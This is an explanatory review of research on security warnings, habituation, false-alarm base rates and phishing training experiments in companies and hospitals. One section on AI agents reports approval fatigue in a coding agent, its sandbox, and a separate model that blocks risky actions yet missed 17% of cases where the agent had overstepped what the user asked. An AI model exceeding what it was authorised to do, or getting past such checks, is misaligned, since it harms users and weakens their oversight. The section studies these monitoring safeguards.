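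Bravo-Lillo and co-authors then tested what happens after heavy repetition. A further 872 people spent up to five minutes dismissing the same dialog as often as they could. One line, which the special designs emphasised, counted how many they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes, that line changed to tell them to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the plain dialog obeyed the first time the new message appeared. The figure was 15% for yellow text on a black background, which had worked surprisingly well on people who saw it once in the game experiment. For designs that delayed people or required an action, it was between 44% and 74%, with retyping the highest.

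The task had nothing to do with security, and an annoying dialog may have given people an extra reason to look for a way out. The experiment also had no group that saw the dialog only a few times, so it could not show how much repetition had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added such a group. With the plain dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Some designs that delayed people also became less effective with repetition, but two that forced people to interact with the changing text showed no such loss.

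These designs take users' time at every warning, including the many that appear when nothing is wrong. People who had to sweep the mouse across the line of text took a median of 37 seconds the first time, mostly to learn what to do, and under five seconds after practice. Even with practice, the design added three to four seconds per dialog, or five to seven minutes a day for someone who sees 100 dialogs.

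Retyping can also put people off harmless actions. In another of the 2013 experiments, people used a dialog to decide whether to give a game extra permissions. When the only permission requested was to store a website cookie, 57% of people with the plain dialog agreed, compared with 23% of those who had to retype the permission to agree. The groups were small, but the result suggests using retyping only for rare and serious decisions.

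### How often a warning is real

Someone who pays full attention to a warning may still be right to ignore it if most warnings like it are false. The chance that a warning is real depends on how common attacks are, the share of attacks the software detects, and the share of safe visits on which it warns by mistake.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 website visits is an attack, and warning software detects 95% of attacks but wrongly warns on 1% of safe visits. Out of 100,000 visits, 100 are attacks, and 95 of these trigger a warning. Of the 99,900 safe visits, 999 also trigger a warning. So only 95 of the 1,094 warnings, or 8.7%, are real. In general, with attack rate *a*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that a warning is real is *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

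| Attacks | False-alarm rate | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90.5% |

Detecting every attack instead of 95% of them would raise the share of warnings that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Because safe visits vastly outnumber attacks, how far a user can trust a warning depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

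Whether it makes sense to ignore a warning depends on how the time lost by heeding it compares with the harm it might prevent. If the office worker loses five minutes by giving up on a page, heeding a warning with an 8.7% chance of being right is worthwhile only if an attack would take up more than about 57 minutes of her time. If the chance is 0.9%, the attack would have to take up about nine hours. A stolen bank password could easily do that, but a stolen password for a recipe site might not. Her employer may calculate differently, because an attacker who gets into her account could harm the whole company.

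Experience can mislead people about the danger. Even if 8.7% of warnings are real, there is a 40% chance that ten in a row will all be false. After such a run, a sensible person might conclude that the warning is worthless. Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them* reports Google's complaint that false certificate warnings teach people only to click "OK". Clicking through is a mistake with phishing warnings based on a checked list of sites, because those are almost always real.

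### Asking people why they went ahead

Click counts and eye movements don't show why users heed or ignore a warning. In a survey published in 2018, Robert Reeder and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons just after each had seen a real browser warning. This method, called experience sampling, doesn't rely on people's memory of a click from weeks ago. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the context. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that further progress would mean fixing a range of smaller misunderstandings.

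The survey conflicts with the habituation experiments less directly than it may seem to. Most Chrome users see at most one certificate warning a month, far fewer than the five a day in the app-store experiment or the dozens in Bravo-Lillo's. The survey also relies on people's own accounts, and someone who clicked without thinking may give a sensible reason afterwards. Still, it is strong evidence against blaming habituation whenever someone clicks through a browser warning. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues report in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts who understand a warning dismiss it if they find it unimportant.

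### Approval requests from AI agents

AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by using software, are a new source of frequent warnings. A coding agent may ask for approval before it edits a file or runs a command, and a browsing agent may ask before it buys something or sends a message. A programmer can see dozens of these requests in a day, which is closer to the conditions of the habituation experiments than to a browser warning once a month.

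Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. The company describes the problem as approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone can't prove this, because someone who carefully reads every request should still approve 99.9% of them if 1 in 1,000 is harmful. To find out whether people are still reading, a researcher would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many people notice, much as Bravo-Lillo and co-authors did with the changed line of text.

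Another of Anthropic's 2026 reports, on how people use Claude Code, suggests that some of the change is deliberate. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. However, people who choose to let the agent run without approval may differ from those who don't. Interrupting the agent also comes too late if it has already done something that can't be undone.

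Anthropic's main response has been to ask less often. In 2025 it added a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit which files the agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach. The agent works without asking inside those limits, which cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. Its later "auto mode" gives many of the remaining decisions to a separate AI model, which blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, this model missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Approval rates don't show how many of those actions a tired programmer would have caught, so they can't be used to compare the two.

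## Email warnings and phishing training tested in one company

Most experiments test either warnings or training, so comparing the two means comparing different people, employers and phishing emails. Lain and colleagues tested both on the same workforce, at a public company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The company already sent staff simulated phishing emails and showed a training page to those who fell for them. The researchers advised it on turning this programme into an experiment, which ran from July 2019 to October 2020.

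### Twelve groups

The company randomly enrolled 14,733 employees, including accountants, managers and shop workers. They knew their employer sometimes sent phishing exercises but didn't know about the study. Over the 15 months, each received eight simulated phishing emails at random times.

One email warned that the employee's password was about to expire, and another had a list of managers attached. Five of the eight emails linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. The company counted clicks and, separately, what the researchers call dangerous actions, such as entering login details on the fake website or enabling macros, which are small programs inside a document that can install harmful software.

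The researchers varied three things. Each employee's simulated phishing emails carried no warning, a short warning or a detailed one. Employees who performed a dangerous action either saw a training page or didn't. Employees who reported a suspicious email either always learned the verdict or learned it only if the email was harmless. These options combine into 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups, and the company randomly assigned each employee to one.

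Researchers call this a factorial design. Its advantage is that every comparison includes everyone. To measure the effect of the training page, for example, the researchers compared the six groups that could see it with the six that couldn't. Both halves of the workforce had the same mixture of warnings.

The paper gives its main results as numbers of clicks, so the comparisons are fair only if the groups were about the same size. The smallest group had 1,223 people and the largest had 1,231, so each type of warning went to between 4,892 and 4,924 people, a difference of less than 1%.

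### Two-thirds fewer clicks

Both warnings were banners at the top of the email, styled like the standard ones in Outlook, the company's email program. The short banner said only that the email looked suspicious, while the detailed one also explained why.

| Banner | Clicks | Clicks per 100 emails | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1 | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6 | 998 |
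| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3 | 893 |

The short banner cut clicks by 64% and dangerous actions by 67%. The detailed banner cut clicks by 67% and dangerous actions by 70%. The small differences in group size could change these percentages by only a fraction of a point.

These banners were passive warnings, but they did far better than Internet Explorer's passive warning, which most people in the experiment by Egelman and colleagues missed at least once. The banner that Petelka and colleagues tested online cut clicks by less, about 43%.

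The detailed banner drew about 10% fewer clicks than the short one, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance or a small real benefit. Having a banner mattered much more than listing reasons in it.

Other kinds of explanation might do better. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 750 people saw warnings with explanations by human writers or by one of two AI models. Explanations that pointed out suspicious features worked better against real phishing, while counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the verdict to change, were better at reducing false alarms. Lain and colleagues' detailed banner listed suspicious features. Because they put banners only on phishing emails, they couldn't have seen an improvement in how people treat genuine ones.

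### The training page

Half of the workforce could receive embedded training. Employees in this half who performed a dangerous action saw a page explaining that the email was an exercise and pointing out the clues they had missed, along with tips, a video and quizzes. A firm that specialises in phishing training had designed the page according to published guidelines, but employees did not have to read it. Employees in the other half who made the same mistake saw no such page.

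| | No training page | Training page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,087 | 3,593 | +16% |
| Dangerous actions | 2,155 | 2,730 | +27% |
| People who clicked on two or more emails | 647 | 801 | +24% |

The half with the training page did worse on every measure, and the differences are too large to be chance. They are also concentrated in a small part of the workforce, because the page appeared only after a dangerous action and so could not affect anyone's first one. Over the 15 months, 3,747 employees performed at least one dangerous action, and random assignment should have put about 1,870 of them in each half. Subtracting these first mistakes leaves roughly 280 repeat mistakes in the half without the page and 860 in the half with it. This rough estimate suggests that the page harmed the people who saw it much more than the 27% in the table implies.

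SecurityWeek reported that the simulated phishing tests themselves were "making things much worse". The experiment can't show that, because all 12 groups received the same tests. To find out whether the tests do harm, the company would have needed a group that received no tests until a final round sent to everyone.

### Why the page may have backfired

Lain and colleagues suggest that the training page gave people a false sense of security. After the experiment, they sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly selected participants, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company's software had just stopped a real attack, while others may have had too much confidence in the IT department. The researchers left open which explanation was right.

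The questionnaire is weak evidence. Only about one participant in eight saw the page during the experiment, so 151 typical respondents would include about 19 who had. People who remembered the page may have been more likely to reply, but the two percentages are probably based on a few dozen people at most. The replies were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again. Someone can feel protected by an employer and still be careful with email. Later interviews for *Content, Nudges and Incentives* offer a little support, since some employees had mistaken such a page for a protective feature.

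Alternatively, the page may have taught people that a suspicious email can be a harmless exercise. An employee who had seen it might click on the next odd email out of curiosity, or type nonsense into the login form to see what happened. For privacy reasons the company did not record whether login details were real, so it would have counted the nonsense as a dangerous action. In the half with the training page, 76% of clicks led to a dangerous action, compared with 70% in the other half. The difference could reflect false security, or people playing along with a test they had recognised. If many did so, the figures overstate the harm the page did.

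Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the page caused the rise, whatever the reason. It is less certain that such pages usually have this effect, because the same research group's 2024 study found fewer repeat mistakes among people who saw a training page. That study used three emails in six weeks instead of eight in 15 months.

### An uneven comparison

The banners cut dangerous actions by about two-thirds, and the training page raised them by about a quarter. But the test favored the banners, because they had an advantage they would not have in everyday use and the training had very little chance to help.

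The company knew which emails were simulated attacks and put a banner on all of them, so detection was perfect. Real detection software misses some attacks and flags some genuine emails by mistake.

The benefit of a banner shrinks in proportion to the share of phishing emails that the software misses. If it flagged half of the phishing emails that reached employees, the short banner would cut clicks by about 32% instead of 64%. The reduction would be smaller if people took a missing banner as a sign of safety.

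The other problem is false alarms. The company did not put the new banners on real emails that its filter found suspicious but let through. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that employees who fell for one simulated email could have learned that a banner meant a definite attack, or even a training exercise. People would have less reason to obey warnings from a less accurate detector. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2021 study of tools that detect phishing websites, which found that greater accuracy led people to trust the tool more appropriately, and that people with well-judged trust relied on it more.

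The experiment also couldn't show whether the banners would keep working. Employees saw a banner about every two months, far less often than participants saw warnings in the experiments where attention faded with repetition. And the company never removed the banners to test whether employees had learned anything from them.

The training was voluntary and reached only people who had already made a mistake. Employees in the half without the training page performed 2,155 dangerous actions, of which about 1,870 were first mistakes. Even if the page had stopped everyone who saw it from ever performing another dangerous action, it would have prevented only the other 280 or so, which is 13%. The training could therefore have achieved at most about a fifth of what the short banner achieved in this experiment.

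This limit comes from embedded training itself and not just from the experiment, since companies commonly use it the same way. It also roughly indicates how good a detector has to be. If software flagged only one phishing email in five and the banner kept its full effect on those, the banner would prevent about as many dangerous actions as a perfect training page. The limit would be higher over a longer period, because more of the mistakes would be repeats.

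A limit on the possible benefit doesn't explain why the page did harm, so an employer choosing between this kind of banner and page still has good reason to choose the banner. The experiment provides much less evidence about mandatory training, which Lain and colleagues did not test. Optional pages may teach little because people don't read them. In the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues, more than half of the visits to such pages ended within ten seconds. The half of employees not shown the page in Lain and colleagues' experiment had also had some training, since the company was already showing employees a training page before the experiment began.

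Lain and colleagues report the effects of banners and training separately, so their totals don't show whether the training page did less harm to people who also got a banner. A company using both would want to know this.

### Employees as detectors

Employees who notice an attack can also help protect colleagues who don't. The company added a button to Outlook for reporting suspicious emails, available to the participants and another 6,300 employees. Over the 15 months, 4,260 participants reported at least one email, and the two groups together sent 18,476 reports.

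About 10% of employees' reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, very probably one of them within five minutes. This is a projection because the company sent its simulated emails at scattered times, while an attacker might send them all at once.

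The number of reports also held steady throughout the experiment, and it rose when two new simulated emails went out in August 2020. The researchers found no sign of fatigue. Individual people may not all have stayed alert, since 90% of those who used the button sent six reports or fewer. But a reporting system can work even if only a few recipients notice something, whereas a banner fails whenever the person reading the email ignores it.

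Telling employees that their reports were correct may help. Those who received this feedback later reported more emails than those who didn't. However, the researchers counted employees as having received it only if they had made at least one correct report, while the comparison group included people who had never made one. Some of the difference may therefore exist because the feedback group was already better at spotting phishing.

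Employees who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop staff at a till, clicked on more phishing links than other employees and were the least likely to report phishing emails. They reported 7.6% of the simulated emails they received, while office workers who used computers all day reported 22%.

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. These figures appear to include the simulated phishing emails, which made up most of the reports. Employees also reported 7,191 other emails, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. The remaining 18% or so were malicious, and this much lower figure is more relevant to a company that wants to catch real attacks.

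To handle the false reports, the company ran every reported email through a second, stricter filter. Its IT staff had to decide only 689 cases, about one and a half a day, and they overruled the software 50 times. In the last five months, employees sent 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and traced these reports to 252 campaigns with 28,830 emails. The company could have begun to remove or flag those emails soon after the first reports.

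Reports could supply some of the detection that banners need. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarises a 2021 experiment by Nguyen, Jensen and colleagues on warnings based on other people's reports. They varied the number and source of the reports, the accuracy of the warnings, and whether users knew how accurate they were. Accuracy mattered most. More accurate warnings helped people catch more phishing, made them more likely to follow the warnings and lowered their anxiety. With fewer than one in five reports of ordinary email pointing to a real attack, a company that turned every report straight into a banner would usually be wrong, so it would need a second check like the one Lain and colleagues used.

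## A randomised trial of phishing training in a hospital system

Lain and colleagues tested a single training page. Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of lesson with no lesson at UC San Diego Health, and also checked whether the hospital system's compulsory annual security course made any difference. Their data covered 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff, who received one simulated phishing email a month in eight months of 2023.

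### Five groups and four orders

The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 people and kept them in the same groups throughout. Four groups received embedded training. Two of the lessons were static pages of tips, and two were interactive exercises with questions about warning signs. One lesson of each kind was generic, and the other was contextual, showing the email the employee had just fallen for as its example.

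The fifth group, the control, saw a "404" error, the message that appears when a web page doesn't exist. A nurse who clicked would probably have thought the link was broken. Telling her about the exercise might have been enough to make her more careful, and the group would then no longer have shown how people behave without the lessons. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the error may still have made some people suspicious. The control group also had to take the annual course, so the trial measured what the lessons added to it.

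The most effective of the ten lures announced a new holiday and sick-leave policy, much like the email to the office worker, and 30.8% of recipients clicked on it. Only 1.8% clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account. Just 7.6% clicked on an email about enrolling for staff benefits, although it also seemed to come from the personnel department.

To stop these differences from distorting the results, the researchers randomly divided each group into four tracks, and each track received its emails in a different order. Everyone on a track got the same email in the same month, whichever lesson they were due to see, so the researchers could compare how trained and untrained people responded to it.

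### The annual course

The annual course was an online module lasting 35 to 40 minutes, according to *Phishing Training Falls Short*, Witts's report of a talk by two of the researchers. Employees took it soon after joining and again each year. Because they had joined at different times, some had finished it a few days before a simulated email arrived, and others more than a year before.

If the course taught people something that they gradually forgot, recent finishers should have clicked less often. Ho and colleagues found no such pattern. The odds of clicking are the chance that a person clicks divided by the chance that she doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. For every additional 30 days since the course, the odds ratio was 0.998 (P = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). The odds of clicking therefore fell very slightly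 as more time passed, whereas forgetting would have raised them.

But the hospital system had no group that skipped the course, so this result doesn't show what the course achieved. A course with a permanent benefit would also produce a flat line. A permanent benefit is unlikely, given how quickly people's scores on security quizzes fall back, but only a comparison with people who had not taken the course could rule it out.

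In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned employees of an American financial technology company to a course of videos with a quiz, the same course with interactive exercises, or a control group that received no course until after the experiment. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Among the 12,049 who had completed a course, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the 462 in the control group.

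The control group was so small because the company needed most staff to take the course for legal reasons. With 462 people, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so the course could have cut clicks by about two points or raised them by three. The result does rule out the large improvements that training companies often advertise.

### Lessons after a click

The embedded lessons at the hospital system reduced clicks only slightly. The table shows clicks per 1,000 employees, converted from the failure rates that Ho and colleagues published. The "lesson" column averages the four groups that received lessons, and the last row is a simple average over all ten lures. The differences come from the unrounded figures.

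| Simulated email | No lesson | Lesson | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login details | 34 | 11 | −23 | −67% |
| Suspended Outlook account | 16 | 19 | +3 | +16% |
| Building evacuation plan | 117 | 86 | −30 | −26% |
| New dress code | 300 | 271 | −29 | −10% |
| New holiday policy | 310 | 308 | −3 | −1% |
| Average of all ten | 138 | 120 | −17 | −13% |

Of 1,000 staff sent an average lure, about 138 would click without the lessons and 120 with them, an absolute reduction of 1.7 percentage points and a relative reduction of 13%. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers estimated that the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower for people in the lesson groups. The groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

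UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the lessons cut the likelihood of clicking by 2%. This is a drop of two percentage points, and the relative reduction is several times larger. The absolute figure matters more to an employer, but changing the lure affects clicking far more than the training does.

Neither the interactive exercises nor the contextual examples produced a visible advantage across everyone who was due to receive them. Averaged over the ten lures, the failure rates of the four lesson groups all fell between 11.9% and 12.2%.

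### Why the lessons taught so little

Ho and colleagues report that about 10% of recipients fell for a typical simulation, so in a workforce of 1,000, some 900 people would see no lesson that month. Many people who avoided one lure clicked on a later one. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked on a lure, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked on at least one, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven.

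More than half of lesson sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the format, between 37% and 51% lasted zero seconds, though script-blocking software may have caused some of these readings. Employees completed only about 24% of sessions, so of the roughly 100 people in 1,000 who clicked in a given month, about 24 would finish the lesson.

Employees probably left most lessons unfinished because they had clicked while trying to do something else and the lesson interrupted them. Boredom from repetition doesn't explain it, since they completed 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones. These interruptions may also explain why training looks better in the laboratory. In one earlier study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, longer than almost anyone at the hospital system did.

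### People who finished the lesson

Employees who completed at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than those who received one without finishing any. But the researchers did not randomly choose who finished. Conscientious employees may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to check a link, in which case they would have been less likely to click even without the lesson.

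Ho and colleagues offer evidence against this explanation. If careful people simply finish more lessons, those who finished static lessons should also have done better, but each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. This argument has some force, but the people who finished static lessons may differ from those who finished interactive ones. To finish a static lesson, people only had to press a button at the bottom of a page, whereas the interactive lessons required an answer to every question, so finishing one could be a better sign of a careful person.

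People could also complete several static lessons only by failing several simulations. The model adjusts for the number of earlier failures, but that may not capture everything that makes someone click repeatedly. Only an experiment that required a random half of employees to finish the interactive lesson could separate the lesson's effect from differences between people who finish it and people who don't. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the 19% result would apply to everyone else.

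### Before-and-after figures

A change of lure can produce a large false improvement in click rates. In the hospital system's control group, which received no training, 31.0% of members clicked on the holiday email but only 1.6% clicked on the suspended-account email, or 95% fewer.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a 52% fall in unsafe actions within six to eight months. During 2024 they sent more than 13,000 simulated emails to about 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of one European holding company. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The researchers presented this as a test of mandatory training, which Lain and colleagues had not studied.

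The researchers randomly divided employees into 30 groups that differed only in the emails they received. Every group had the training. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. It was lowest in August, at 2.8%, when many employees were on holiday. The 31 email templates had failure rates ranging from 0% to 36%, so the mix of templates in any month could shift the result considerably. Training may well have contributed to the fall, but without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show by how much.

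Tóth and colleagues also write that employees who received feedback after a mistake were 70% less likely to repeat it. The figure comes from their finding that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another, not from a comparison with people who received no feedback. Across the whole study, 5.1% of emails led to an unsafe action. If everyone had that chance of an unsafe action on each email and learned nothing, a person would have a 77% chance of getting through five more emails without one.

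Training companies publish similar figures for far larger groups. IT-Online's *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (2026) reports that, according to the training company KnowBe4, the share of employees at African organisations likely to fall for a phishing email drops from 35.9% to 7.4% after a year of training. The global data cover 14.8 million users, but a large sample doesn't make up for the lack of an untrained group. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) describes an analysis by another company, Pistachio, in which click rates rose for the first six months and then fell by 27% by the twelfth. Pistachio suggests that harder and more frequent tests may explain the rise, but changes in the tests might also explain the fall.

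Comparing people who clicked with people who didn't creates a different problem, because clicking triggers the lesson. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* includes an analysis of 17 phishing simulations sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email, and therefore saw a lesson, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. After adjusting for stable differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, the paper estimates that a click and its lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and concludes that most repeat clicking reflects who the employees are. Even this estimate can't show whether the lesson itself did harm, since everyone who clicked saw one. The hospital trial could separate the lesson from the click because some people who clicked saw an error page instead.

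### The defence of training

Roger Grimes works for KnowBe4, which produced the hospital system's annual course. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, he dismisses results like these as coming from "limited, sub-optimal studies" that never run training as his company recommends, at least once a month. He says regular training cuts failure rates from more than 30% to under 5%, and he acknowledges his bias. His figures, too, compare rates before and after training. The hospital system sent its simulations monthly, so infrequent testing can't explain the weak result, although most employees received a lesson much less often.

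David Badanes, a security training specialist, makes the argument more carefully in *Does Security Awareness Training Even Work?*, a podcast from Hoxhunt, another training company. He agrees that generic annual courses and occasional tests don't work, and calls the hospital study "an indictment of bad programs". He would replace them with short, frequent exercises that get harder as people improve. Ho and colleagues concede part of this. They cannot rule out that a very different method, such as individual teaching by a live instructor, would work much better, but they add that an employer would have to be able to afford it.

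Poor engagement is the best evidence for defenders of training, because people who close a lesson immediately can't learn from it. But the experiment by Rozema and Davis weakens this defence, since its trained employees had all completed a mandatory course, half of them with interactive exercises. Training did seem to help people with the most convincing emails, while making them slightly worse at spotting easy ones. But only about 170 people in the control group would have received a hard email, too few to establish whether the training helped.

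Other defenders argue that researchers are measuring the wrong thing. McKerchar writes in *Phake phishing* that a single click can let an attacker in, so cutting the click rate from 30% to 10% achieves little. His company, Sophos, instead counts how many employees report a suspicious email and how quickly. Ho and colleagues didn't measure reporting, but Rozema and Davis found that 9.7% of trained employees reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

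Better training could plausibly work, but supporters of this claim have so far relied on customer data with no untrained group. KnowBe4's latest report covers 64,000 organisations. The company could test its recommended programme if some of these organisations delayed training for a randomly chosen part of their staff and sent everyone the same emails in the meantime.

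## Immediate feedback, delayed feedback and simple reminders

Embedded training is given at the moment of a mistake but is meant to have a lasting effect. Trials that compare a lesson with no lesson can show whether it helps or harms, but not whether the effect comes from the tips, their timing or the reminder that phishing exists.

The possible explanations lead to different predictions. If the tips cause the improvement, a message without them should help less. If the timing matters, the same lesson should help less if people get it a day later. If people mainly need reminding, any message that brings phishing to mind should help for a while, and the benefit should fade once the messages stop.

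### Feedback at a Florida health organisation

For *Phishing feedback* (2024), researchers randomly selected 11,802 employees of a health organisation in Florida and sent each two simulated phishing emails two weeks apart. The study ran in three waves, in July 2021, October 2021 and March 2022. By mistake, 957 people took part in more than one wave, so the researchers counted only their first wave, which left 10,844 people.

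Employees in the feedback group who fell for the first email immediately saw a page explaining the test, with tips and advice to report suspicious messages. Those who had ignored the email received a message a week later that congratulated them and stressed the importance of reporting. The comparison group received no feedback.

| Response to the first email | Response to the second email | No feedback | Feedback |
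|---|---|---|---|
| Fell for it | Fell for it | 50% | 40% |
| Fell for it | Reported it | 15% | 19% |
| Ignored it | Fell for it | 22% | 20% |
| Ignored it | Reported it | 7% | 10% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the rise in reporting among people who had fallen for the first email. In the second and third waves, the first email contained a link and the second an attachment, so the benefit carried over to a slightly different kind of deceptive email.

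The drop from 50% to 40% is much larger than the drop from 22% to 20%, but it applies to far fewer people. Across the three waves, about 9% of employees fell for the first email and 80% ignored it. In a workforce of 1,000, feedback would therefore prevent about 9 mistakes among those who fell for the first email and about 16 among those who ignored it. The 16 is a rough figure because the published percentages are rounded, but much of the benefit apparently came from a delayed message to people who had ignored the first email.

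The experiment doesn't show that feedback has to be immediate, because no group received the same page later, as the researchers acknowledge. They also leave open whether people had learned something or were afraid of being caught again. They sent only one follow-up email, so they couldn't tell how long the benefit lasted.

### Whether the lesson must come at once

The case for immediate feedback draws on research about "teachable moments", times when people are unusually ready to change. *Phishing feedback* cites a study of patients who abused alcohol, in which counselling had twice the effect on later behaviour if it took place within two days of an emergency admission. An early phishing experiment also found that people learned more from material they saw after falling for an attack than from the same material in an ordinary email. But someone who clicks because she is in a hurry may not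 stop to read the lesson.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* tested delayed feedback at a Swiss company with around 60,000 employees. Between August and October 2021, the company sent 4,554 of them three simulated phishing emails, at least two weeks apart. Some who entered login details on the fake website saw a training page at once, as usual. Others got a link to the page by email the next morning. In a third variation, employees received a "deterrent" email, either instead of the lesson or alongside it, warning that another failure would lead to compulsory training. The company did not tell employees in the control group when they failed a test.

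The table covers people who fell for at least one email. It shows how many of them fell for two of the three emails, and how many for all three.

| What the company sent after a mistake | People | Fell for two | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson the next morning | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Deterrent email, no lesson | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
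| Lesson at once and deterrent email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Every group did significantly better than the control group. The delayed lesson seems to have worked better than the immediate one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Supervisors also made sure that people completed the delayed training within seven days, whereas the immediate page was optional, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. It is still good evidence that an employer can wait a day.

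Yin, Mullarkey and colleagues (2024), in *Timing of Feedback After Phishing Simulations*, compared embedded training, which gives immediate feedback to people who click, with non-embedded training, which sends feedback later to everyone. In 2025 they published three randomised field experiments on this comparison in *MIS Quarterly*. According to the University of South Florida's *Falling for "fake" phishing*, thousands of students received simulated emails, followed by immediate feedback for those who clicked or by messages days later. The researchers then tracked how many fell for further simulations over the following weeks and months.

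The researchers concluded that giving everyone feedback protects people better, and that it kept them alert for "months". The university's announcement does not include the size of the benefit or the number of months it lasted, so an employer can't judge from it whether the improvement is worth the trouble. The participants were also students, who may have less email to get through than office workers and less to lose by clicking.

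One of the researchers, Gert-Jan de Vreede, suggests in Stevens Institute of Technology's *Casting a Wider Net to Detect Phishing Scams* that immediate criticism embarrasses people and makes them defensive. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the delayed message reached everyone, including people who would click next time. The Florida figures fit it. To test the embarrassment explanation, researchers would have to send the delayed message only to those who clicked and compare them with people who got the same message immediately.

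KnowBe4, the training vendor, supported the project with software licences for more than 12,000 users, technical expertise and research funding. The findings are awkward for KnowBe4 because they count against a practice that the industry recommends. But non-embedded training still requires companies to buy simulated phishing, and KnowBe4 has told the researchers that it will change its approach to reflect their results.

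### Messages without a lesson

The deterrent emails at the Swiss company contained no advice about spotting phishing. The company sent them the morning after a mistake, with a copy to the employee's manager. People who received only these emails entered their login details again about as rarely as people who saw the lesson, and they clicked less. Among those who had made a mistake, 6.6% of the deterrent group clicked on all three phishing emails, compared with 12.6% of the group that saw the lesson at once and 15.0% of the control group. Adding the lesson to the deterrent brought no significant further improvement.

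Employees in the deterrent group who failed twice then had to complete the training. The researchers found no benefit from this either, but only about 20 people had to do it, and some of them received no later email that could have shown an improvement. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Interviews help explain why the tips added so little. The researchers spoke to 25 employees, 20 of whom had fallen for at least two emails, and almost all said they had not read the training page. One said, "I closed it as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test". The few who had read it felt they already knew its contents, even though they had fallen for all three emails. They blamed the number of messages they had to handle, and several said that occasional reminders helped. The interviewees were volunteers from about 200 people the company had invited, and people may overestimate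 how much they know, but their accounts fit the experiment's results.

The researchers conclude that embedded training works as a reminder, but their evidence is indirect because they never tested a reminder on its own. The deterrent email went well beyond a reminder, since it told employees personally that they had failed, threatened them with compulsory training and informed their managers. Other experiments suggest that these additions matter. At a manufacturing company, Kim, Lee and Kim studied employees who had fallen for a simulated email. A randomly chosen group received a visit from the security team, temporarily lost access to the company's internal network, had to write an explanation and were told that their performance review might suffer. They were 25 percentage points less likely to fall for the next email than those who were not punished.

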